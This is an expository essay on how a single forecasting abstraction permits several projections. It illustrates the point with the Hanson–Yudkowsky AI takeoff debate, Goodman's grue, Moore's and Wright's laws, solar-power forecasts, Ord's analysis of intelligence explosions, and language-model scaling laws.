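# Auditing forecasts for alternative projections of the same abstraction

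## One abstraction, several projections

People who forecast technology decades ahead usually work from an abstraction, a simplified description such as a law, a curve or an analogy that keeps some features of past cases and drops the rest. They show that it fits past observations, then use it to predict the future. To make the prediction, they also have to decide which quantity will keep growing, for how long, and what level of it would bring about the predicted event. A good fit to the past may not settle any of these choices. Auditing a forecast for alternative projections means revisiting those choices and asking what others the same abstraction would have allowed.

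The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem in a December 2008 blog post, "Underconstrained Abstractions". The post was part of a long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over how quickly an AI might improve itself, later reprinted as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky complained that many futurists dwell on the past events that seem to support their abstractions and then "just assume a single application forward". His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote at length about the computing power of the human brain and much less about whether AI should be expected to arrive when a machine matches that power.

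Yudkowsky's post describes two gaps. The first is between the record and the abstraction, since several descriptions may fit the same observations and past success does not single one out. The second is between the abstraction and the future, since people who agree on the description may still project it forward in more than one way. (His questions about what drives Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, are a borderline case.) An audit for alternative projections addresses the second gap. The auditor accepts the forecaster's abstraction and checks how many different answers it permits.

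### The terms, on a small case

Suppose a workshop has one worker in its first year, then two, four and eight, and makes 10, 20, 40 and 80 chairs. Output is ten chairs per worker in every year. This abstraction fits the four-year record perfectly, but a forecaster can't use it to predict output in year five without an assumption about hiring.

| Year | Workers | Chairs made | Staff keeps doubling | Staff stops at eight |
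|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | unknown | unknown | 160 | 80 |

A forward application is the set of choices that turns an abstraction into a statement about the future, called a projection. The last two columns show the projections from two forward applications of the same abstraction. Both agree with every recorded figure, so further study of the old accounts would not help us choose between them. Better evidence that each worker makes ten chairs would not help either, because both projections depend equally on that fact.

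Whether the difference matters depends on what someone wants to know. A buyer who needs 150 chairs in year five gets them only if the staff doubles, while a buyer who needs 60 gets them either way. For the second buyer, these are equivalent projections, meaning that they give the same answer to the question asked, within a stated tolerance and period. The period can matter as much as the quantity. If hiring stops one year later, at sixteen workers, output in year five is 160 chairs, the same as if doubling had continued. In year six, output is still 160, but continued doubling would have raised it to 320.

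A hidden alternative is a forward application that fits the record, changes the answer and does not appear in the forecast. If a consultant reports a steady ten chairs per worker and then forecasts "160 next year" without mentioning hiring, the hiring stop is a hidden alternative. If the consultant writes "160, provided the workshop takes on eight more people", the alternative is no longer hidden, though the forecast may still turn out wrong. A rival abstraction, such as "Output doubles every year, whatever the staff", also fits the record, but a critic who proposes it is disputing the description itself rather than accepting it and questioning its use, as one who asks about hiring does.

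### Hanson and Yudkowsky on vetting

Hanson proposed a reasonable remedy for loose abstractions. In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he warned that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should test them "near", on cases they know well, before applying them "far", where they know little. For example, an astronomer who explains the great voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should ask where one might find or make some of that matter close to home. For machine intelligence, Hanson preferred to borrow from the economics of growth, where researchers had spent decades testing their abstractions against data and against one another. On this view, confidence in applying an abstraction should depend on how thoroughly it has been vetted and how far the new use is from the cases on which it was tested.

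Yudkowsky doubted that the borrowing was as neutral as it sounded. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an abstraction is a boundary that groups some things together to make predictions, and that anyone who puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one group has already made most of the argument. Hanson replied that the grouping came from the growth literature and was not arbitrary.

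Yudkowsky also asked which abstractions that could be tested before humans existed would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers would have lacked the evidence to do a decent job of predicting it. This weakens the rule of testing near less than it seems to, because observers with so little evidence would have had no good way to choose an untested abstraction either.

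The more telling reply was that an abstraction can pass its tests without the data constraining it. Yudkowsky took his example from the theory of recombinant growth, which Weitzman (1998) set out in *Recombinant growth*. In this theory new ideas come from old ones recombined, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. If people combine *N* ideas three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

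*N*! / (3! × (*N* − 3)!)

which is 161,700 for a hundred ideas and about 166 million for a thousand. Possible ideas soon outnumber anyone's capacity to explore them. Weitzman accordingly places the ultimate limit on growth in the work of processing potential ideas into usable form. But then, Yudkowsky observed, the formula has dropped out. Combining ideas two at a time would also give more than people could explore, and so would many other accounts of where ideas come from. The only proposition that history tests is that there are more ideas than people to exploit them.

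Hanson asked whether this made the whole field useless as a source of abstractions. Yudkowsky said no, and allowed that growth theory might work well for an economy that spends the usual share of its money on research. The problem arises when someone applies the theory to a world where research has become very cheap. Explorers might no longer be scarce there, and the supply and quality of ideas, which the record had barely constrained, would begin to determine the result. Later work in economics supports the point that growth data place few limits on this part of the theory. Jones (2022) describes in *Recipes and Economic Growth* an earlier model that treated ideas as random draws and relied on a Pareto distribution, in which extremely good ideas are comparatively common. Jones gets growth from thin-tailed distributions, in which such ideas are much rarer, by letting the number of draws rise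 combinatorially. An economist therefore can't tell from steady growth alone which account of ideas is right.

The last part of the exchange concerned fairness. Yudkowsky asked Hanson which vetted abstraction would show how computing would have progressed if computers had been able to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time from 1970 onwards. Hanson offered a paper of his own, built on one of the simplest standard growth models, and called it early and crude. Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds that think faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take on before it became a new and unvetted one. Unless Hanson could state the criterion, it might rule out only the models whose conclusions he disliked.

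Hanson answered that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and thinking speed. Yudkowsky replied that, as software managers know well, a hundred times as many people do not achieve what the original group would achieve in a hundred times as long. Hanson then accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in the research sector.

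Projections that agree on past data can differ widely outside it, as a formula shows. Let research labour be *L* = *N* × *s*^*a*, where *N* is the number of researchers, *s* is their speed of thought relative to a human and *a* is an unknown exponent. Throughout economic history *s* has been about 1, so *L* equals *N* whatever the value of *a*, and we cannot tell from the historical record whether *a* is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. For researchers who think a hundred times faster, those values multiply research labour by 10, 100 and 1,000. Yudkowsky's argument rules out the lowest figure, because an owner of computers a hundred times faster could instead run a hundred times as many researchers at the old speed, or whichever mix worked best. Neither this argument nor decades of checking the link between research labour and output would settle whether the right figure is 100 or 1,000.

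Hanson's rule can cover applications of an abstraction to the future as well as the abstraction itself. In his later essay *Vet Abstractions*, he warns readers not to accept "proposed abstractions and applications" on trust, and recommends trying them on examples and checking related abstractions against each other. A reviewer of the chair forecast could do this by checking how long other workshops that had grown as fast kept hiring. The method fails when the thing about to change has been the same in every known case, as the speed of human thought has been in all known research.

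### Goodman's new riddle of induction

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how far this problem extends. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, every emerald examined before a certain time *t* is green, and people take this as support for the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman then introduces the word "grue" for anything that is either examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue.

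Every emerald in the record is grue, because each was green and was examined before *t*, which satisfies the definition. Each report of a green emerald is therefore also a report of a grue one, and no observation made before *t* could favour either "all emeralds are green" or "all emeralds are grue" over the other. Yet for an emerald first examined after *t*, the first claim predicts green and the second predicts blue. Goodman adds that, by choosing a suitable predicate, one can find equal support for any prediction at all.

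Goodman argued that whether a predicate mentions a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. This was his reply to the common first objection that "grue" cheats by mentioning one. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards, so "green" would be the word that mentioned a date. Because the two vocabularies are symmetric, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, nothing in the grammar or meaning of a predicate can mark it as fit for induction.

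Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have often used "green", and other words for the same class of things, in past predictions, and have hardly ever used "grue". When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. This describes how people choose between hypotheses, but it is less clear whether they should choose this way. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) argues that facts about entrenchment are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature. The paradox in the title is that a person's past uses of a word are consistent with more than one rule for using it. If that is right, the history of the word "green" can also be read in several ways, and Goodman cannot use it to settle how to read other records.

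For forecasters, entrenchment stops being useful even sooner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman had a separate class, "nonprojectible", for hypotheses that conflict when neither overrides the other. Growth forecasts often belong to this class, because "keeps doubling" and "levels off" are both long-used predicates with many successful predictions. Entrenchment rules out a grue-like hiring policy for the workshop, but it doesn't rule out either of the two columns in the table.

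### Why most curves do not matter

A sceptic might now say that the exercise is hopeless, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. The mathematics is correct. Take the doubling curve for the workshop, which gives 160 chairs in year five, and add to it

*c* × (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3)(*t* − 4)

where *t* is the year and *c* is any number. The added term is zero in each of the first four years, so the new curve fits the record as well as the old one did. In year five it equals 24*c*, and by choosing *c* one can obtain any output one likes. Setting *c* to −10/3, for instance, gives 80 chairs.

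A reviewer can still ignore nearly all of these curves once someone states a question. If the buyer only needs to know whether the workshop can deliver 150 chairs, every curve in the infinite family implies either yes or no, and the many that imply yes are equivalent projections. A question that calls for a number leaves more curves to consider, but a stated tolerance keeps the list finite over any bounded range.

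Each remaining curve needs a reason behind it. The hiring stop and the curve with *c* = −10/3 both give 80 chairs in year five. Workshops do stop hiring when the money for wages runs out or the building is full. The second curve was chosen only to reach 80, and it gives minus 80 chairs in year six. The kind of general knowledge Hanson wanted to use, about other workshops and about what chairs are, immediately rules out that curve.

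Forecasters have to give a reason for their preferred application too. "Staff keeps doubling" is no more a default than "staff stops at eight", because the next doubling requires finding eight new workers. Yudkowsky's demand for evenhandedness applies here again, though he did not always meet it himself. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, recommends picturing several possible futures and asking whether anything prohibits each one. One reader complained in the comments that he had used the opening to go back to "concentrating all your strength into one prediction".

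Even a sound list of alternatives doesn't establish how likely each one is. Hanson imagines a start-up that surveys many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all predict either slow or explosive growth. The founders argue that even a 0.1% chance of explosive growth justifies the investment. Hanson replies that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many of the models predict explosive growth. He was criticizing Yudkowsky's argument that a self-improving AI would either stall or take off, but Yudkowsky mocks the same mistake in a man who puts his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he either wins or doesn't. Similarly, a reviewer who spots the hiring stop has found a premise missing from the forecast of 160 chairs, but the likelihood of the stop depends on the order book and the wage bill.

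## Moore's law and the choice of driving variable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his estimate to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. People usually plot Moore's law with time on the horizontal axis, which makes time the driving variable, the quantity they measure progress against. But over the same decades manufacturers made more chips, spent more on factories and employed more researchers. Any of these could replace time on the axis, and a smooth curve would still fit.

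| Driving variable | Reading of the record | What would separate it from the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Chips improve by a fixed proportion every year | Nothing |
| Cumulative production | They improve by a fixed proportion each time the total number ever made doubles | Demand for chips slows down or surges |
| Investment | They improve by a fixed proportion each time spending doubles | Investors refuse to pay for dearer factories |
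| Researchers' thinking | They improve by a fixed proportion for each year that researchers spend thinking | Researchers think faster |

The investment reading can draw on Rock's law. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, a review of the economics of DNA sequencing, this law holds that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. If transistors per chip double every two years, their number has grown as the square of the factory's cost. The investment reading implies that chips would stop improving if factory costs stopped rising, while the calendar reading implies that they would keep improving at the same rate. The calendar reading is more plausible than it might seem, because chip makers have used Moore's law as a timetable for their own research.

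These readings can be one abstraction or several, depending on how the forecaster states the claim. A forecaster who shows that chips have improved at a steady rate, and then names the year in which they will be good enough for some purpose, has chosen calendar time as part of the forward application. The other readings are then hidden alternatives under the same abstraction. But if the forecaster argues explicitly that time rather than production drives progress, a critic who prefers production is proposing a rival abstraction.

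### Wright's law and Sahal's observation

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture, reported in 1936 that the cost of building a given aeroplane fell by the same share each time the total number built doubled. If *x* is cumulative production and *y* is the cost of one unit, Wright's law is

*y* = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

where *B* and *w* are constants. Each doubling of production multiplies cost by 2^(−*w*), so a *w* of 0.5 means a fall of about 29% per doubling. To compare the two laws, researchers restate Moore's as a steady exponential fall in cost over time, and they apply the name to any technology that behaves this way:

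*y* = *C* × *e*^(−*mt*)

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the laws coincide when production grows exponentially. Suppose that *x* = *A* × *e*^(*gt*). Then *t* = ln(*x*/*A*)/*g*, and putting this into Moore's law gives

*y* = *C* × (*x*/*A*)^(−*m*/*g*)

which is Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*.

If a component's cost halves every two years while its cumulative production doubles every year, each halving of cost goes with two doublings of production. Two laws then fit the record perfectly, one in which cost halves every two years and one in which cost varies as cumulative production to the power −0.5. Their forecasts differ if demand weakens and cumulative production doubles only every two years. Over the next ten years, the law based on time gives five more halvings, a 32-fold fall in cost. The law based on production gives a fall by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, because production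 doubles only five times.

Real technologies come close to this pattern. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated the three rates separately for 51 products. Four of the products appear below, with *m* and *g* as continuous yearly rates (0.498 is a fall of about 39% a year).

| Technology | Fall in cost, *m* | Growth of cumulative production, *g* | *m*/*g* | *w*, estimated directly |
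|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is poorest for wind turbines, whose production grew unevenly. Sahal's result is exact only for steady growth. For transistors, the two readings fit almost equally well. But if production growth had halved at the end of that record, costs would have fallen over the next ten years by about 145-fold on the calendar reading and about 12-fold on the production reading.

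### Testing the laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six laws of this kind on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they included a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law based on current yearly output, and two combinations. They tested the laws by hindcasting, which meant taking each past year in turn, fitting a law to the data available by then, and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. This gave them 37,745 forecast errors.

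Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The differences between laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. One of the combined laws, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the team dropped it from the comparison.

The laws performed about equally well because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and *w* was close to *m*/*g* across the data, as Sahal's formula implies. Nagy and colleagues concluded that their database had too few examples of non-exponential production growth to tell the laws apart. The 62 technologies are therefore little better than one as evidence of what happens when production growth changes.

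In their own hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues also found Wright's law only slightly ahead. They point out that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years and so looks much like a time trend. Their hindcasts also used the actual later production figures for Wright's law, which a real forecaster would have to predict, so even its slight lead may be overstated.

The Second World War provided the missing variation, because American arms production rose steeply after 1940 and later fell, for reasons that had more to do with the battlefield than with prices. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity, along with cost data for more than 500 military products. They attribute the fall in costs about equally to production experience and to a time trend independent of it. Yearly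 output alone is a poor guide to cost. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per vehicle continued to fall.

An even split would give the component in the example a third projection. Half of its original rate of improvement would continue regardless of production, and the other half would slow as production does, so ten years would bring 3.75 halvings, or a fall of about 13-fold. The even split is an average, and products varied widely in the wartime data. Some technologies fit neither law. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment for making hydrogen, cites nuclear reactors, whose costs have risen worldwide as experience accumulated, although South Korea seems to have been an exception.

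### The choice of what to measure

Forecasters also choose what goes on the vertical axis. Until the early 2000s, manufacturers raised both the clock speed of processors (cycles per second) and the number of transistors, and people could treat either as "computing power". In the mid-2000s clock speeds stalled at three or four gigahertz, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several cores on one chip.

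Someone who assumed in 2004 that the speed of a 3-gigahertz processor would double every two years would have predicted 96 gigahertz by 2014. Desktop chips that year ran at around 4 gigahertz. Moore's law had not failed, since it concerned the number of components, and chipmakers had used extra components to add cores. For work that divides easily, such as rendering separate frames of a film, the extra cores were nearly as good as extra speed. They helped much less with calculations in which every step needs the result of the one before.

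Cost forecasts have the same problem when the product changes. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, note that the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, but that Ford then moved on to better, more expensive cars. A forecast of the price of "a Ford" would have been wrong even if the cost of a given level of performance had kept falling.

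A total cost can also combine parts that follow different trends. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) finds that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up a larger share of the total. Projecting the parts separately gives wind power a cost floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a simple curve fitted to the total would miss.

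### Official forecasts of solar power

The best-known run of errors in this field came from forecasters who expected growth to stop. The main scenario in the 2018 edition of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* had new solar installations declining steadily to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 634 gigawatts of solar in 2025.

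The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey described the pattern in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook held yearly installations at about their current level. When installations rose, the agency raised its starting point to match and again projected no growth from there. A review of the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, summarized in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), found that even the most progressive scenarios were far too low, so the errors can't be excused on the grounds that these were scenarios and not predictions. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so its problem was not with forecasting in general.

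In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the solar forecasts second in a "hall of fame" of forecasts that wrongly predicted growth was about to level off. Alexander grants that every exponential must flatten eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just when someone makes a forecast. A flat line was a legitimate alternative to continued growth when the agency first drew it, but after installations had risen for several years instead, the agency needed a better argument for drawing it again.

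In early November 2026 Hannam (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reported on a new book about the IEA's underestimates. By the end of the month, according to Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, the IEA expected 547 gigawatts of new solar in 2026, a fall of 14%, mainly because China had made solar producers sell at market prices. The research firm BloombergNEF had still forecast 649 gigawatts in August but later cut this to 556. Øvrebø calls the fall the first in more than a decade, whereas Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) counts it as the first since 2018. Anyone who had learned from the IEA's record to extend the curve would have been wrong in 2026.

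The choice between time and production as the driving variable also matters again when deployment slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They project that solar power will cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios. They use Moore's law for simplicity but report both results and call the choice of method an open question.

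Their projection for wind is 43 dollars. The two solar figures are equivalent projections for the question of whether solar will be cheaper than wind in 2050, but not for a manufacturer whose process is profitable only when electricity costs less than 10 dollars.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Chip designers have so far thought at a constant speed, so a year of research has been the same as a calendar year. Yudkowsky asked Hanson about researchers running on computers from 1970 onwards, a case in which the two would differ. Hanson replied with a growth model based on "learning by doing", in which productivity rises with the amount of practice. This is close to Wright's choice of driving variable, though by Yudkowsky's account the model treated Moore's law as an outside trend that only made machine labour cheaper.

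Yudkowsky worked out his own case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same debate. He began by asking how much Intel's engineers would gain from having computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that they would gain very little, perhaps taking 17 months per doubling instead of 18, because their computers were not holding them back. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on ten-year-old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link more of the old machines together.

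He then supposed that the engineers, and the whole economy around them, ran as software on the chips they made. In ordinary history computer speed *s* grows as *e*^*t*, with suitable units for time. We could equally say that it grows as *e*^*y*, where *y* is the time researchers have experienced, because *y* and *t* have always advanced together. Once the researchers run on the chips, their experienced time passes at the speed of the chips:

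d*y*/d*t* = *s* = *e*^*y*

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which goes to infinity at the finite time *C*. If the researchers move to new chips only after each complete doubling, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and the whole series adds up to 36 months. If they upgrade continuously, as the equation assumes, the solution reaches infinity in about 26 months.

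Yudkowsky did not expect speed to become infinite, because physics would prevent it. He thought research might also stall on the way, though if researchers were running 64 times as fast, a stall of ten research years would last only about eight weeks for people outside. He assumed that robots and sensors would keep pace. He also assumed that chips with more cores would still speed up a simulated brain, because brains do so much in parallel, and this assumption mattered after the mid-2000s. Hanson objected that the model was "extremely stark" and left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include. He added that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not produce accelerating growth.

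### When feedback leads to infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord took up the question of which loops do accelerate, and how far, in August 2026. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with an equation that economists often use for AI systems that help to improve AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is some measure of capability, and *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite time, called a singularity. In this family of equations, all growth faster than exponential therefore ends in a singularity. Ord does not expect anything physical to become infinite, but the curve might fit well for some time before it fails.

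That result depends on the functional form. Ord replaces *kA*^*r* with any function *f*(*A*) that stays positive. Gaining a small amount d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level *A*₀:

*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if this integral is finite. For *f*(*A*) = *A*² and a starting level of 1, it equals 1. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the time to reach a level *A* grows as log log *A*, extremely slowly but without limit. Capability then rises as an exponential of an exponential and never becomes infinite.

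| Rate of improvement *f*(*A*) | Growth of *A* over time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √*A* | Quadratic | No |
| *A* | Exponential | No |
| *A* log *A* | Double exponential | No |
| *A* (log *A*)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| *A*² | Hyperbolic | Yes |

An improvement rate of *A* log *A* could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. A forecaster would struggle to tell this rate from a power law such as *A*^1.1, which leads to a singularity. With natural logarithms, *A* log *A* is the larger of the two from about *A* = 3 until *A* passes roughly 3 × 10^15. So for most of any record we could hope to collect, the process that never reaches infinity would be improving faster at each level of capability.

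Ord's more important correction is to account for what he calls generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can help. Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and grows by *A*² per unit of time. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit. If it grows only once per generation, and each generation takes one unit, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is very fast but finite at every step. With a fixed generation time, no rate of improvement can produce a singularity.

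A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation times must shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2, whereas 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. The size of each generation's improvement hardly matters, as long as capability grows without limit. Yudkowsky's researchers meet the condition because each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the same mechanism in 1985, and Moravec later showed that it can work without chips improving exponentially. But a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades to develop, and a better training method can take months. Ord thinks it very unlikely that such times can approach zero.

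If generation times have a floor, and each generation improves capability by a fixed proportion, Ord expects growth to speed up as machines take over the research, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off at some limit. While growth is speeding up, it might look hyperbolic. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, *A* would grow only as *e*^(0.05*t*²), which has no singularity. So we could not tell from a measured acceleration in AI research which of these curves it was following.

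The choice of measure can change the description too. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking logarithms can turn faster-than-exponential growth into something slower, but it cannot remove a singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. Change can also be rapid without a singularity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

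## Scaling laws and what they imply for larger models

Developers of large language models usually measure progress against the computation they spend on training. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct tokens is 14%, its loss is −ln 0.14, or about 1.97 nats per token. A neural scaling law is a formula that relates this loss to the resources used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of model size, amount of data and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

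The form in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Researchers estimate the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* by training many smaller models. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, a total called compute and written *C*.

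A forecaster who has shown that loss falls as a power law still has to judge how developers will divide compute between model size and data, whether both can keep growing, how far beyond the fitted range the exponents hold, and what a model with a given loss can do.

### Dividing compute between model and data

Suppose a developer with a fixed budget makes the model 1% larger. The training data must then shrink by about 1%. The model-size term falls by about *α*% of itself and the data term rises by about *β*% of itself, so the best division is the one at which *αA*/*N*^*α* equals *βB*/*D*^*β*. Replacing *D* with *C*/6*N* gives the optimal size:

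*N* ∝ *C*^(*β*/(*α* + *β*))

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. For a developer with 100 times more compute, the first estimate implies training a model about 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much data. The second implies a model about ten times larger and ten times as much data.

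Developers at first followed Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They then used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This showed that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but with only these two comparable runs at large scale, the team could not tell whether 0.46 or 0.50 was the better exponent.

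Two groups later worked out why the estimates differed. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a negligible part of a very large model, but they make up about half of one with 20 million parameters, and Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann's formula, counted parameters as Kaplan did over the same range of sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. When parameters are counted this way, a power law fits well over a limited range, but the true relation is not a power law.

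*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduces Kaplan's setup and then corrects it step by step, using over 900 training runs. It starts from Kaplan's raw estimate of 0.88, which Kaplan's team had lowered to 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. The table gives the results for one of the paper's two datasets. Each step keeps the earlier corrections, except that the last one drops the decay schedule.

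| Training setup | Exponent | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of training | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate to model size | 0.497 | 0.997 |

Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from a low value. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, and it was so long that small models needed extra data to complete it. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate decay, but correcting the decay moved the exponent by only 0.03.

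All five exponents fit their own data almost perfectly, so a reviewer in 2020 who checked only the fit would have had no reason to doubt the exponent of 0.73. The error was treating one laboratory's training practices as a property of language models, and other researchers found it by training models differently.

Hoffmann's paper contained a mistake too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of Hoffmann's graphs and refitted the formula. They got an exponent of 0.51, whereas the published constants had implied about 0.45. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors instead of adding them up. For the same reason, the team reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. The published constants implied around 70 tokens per parameter,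 although Chinchilla had used 20. The refit gives about 20, in agreement with Hoffmann's other two methods.

Even with the exponent settled at about 0.5, a forecaster could misjudge how large real models will be, because the optimum minimizes training compute without counting the compute needed to run the model. Under Besiroglu's constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much data. Training it would take 30% more compute, but running it would take about half as much, which is worthwhile for a company with many customers.

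### Whether both inputs can keep growing

Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla's size and data and gets 100 times more compute. The table shows the loss that Besiroglu's constants predict for different ways of using that compute.

| Use of the extra compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| Equal growth in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |
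| Kaplan's division | 2 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 1.890 |
| Larger model only | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.909 |
| More data only | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 1.913 |

Equal growth and Kaplan's division project nearly the same loss, but equal growth requires almost three times as much text. The choice between them therefore matters much more when forecasting when developers will run out of text.

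If the data stop growing at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.892. Increasing both model size and data tenfold gives a lower loss. Developers can reuse text, but Hoffmann's models were trained on each token at most once, so the constants do not cover reuse.

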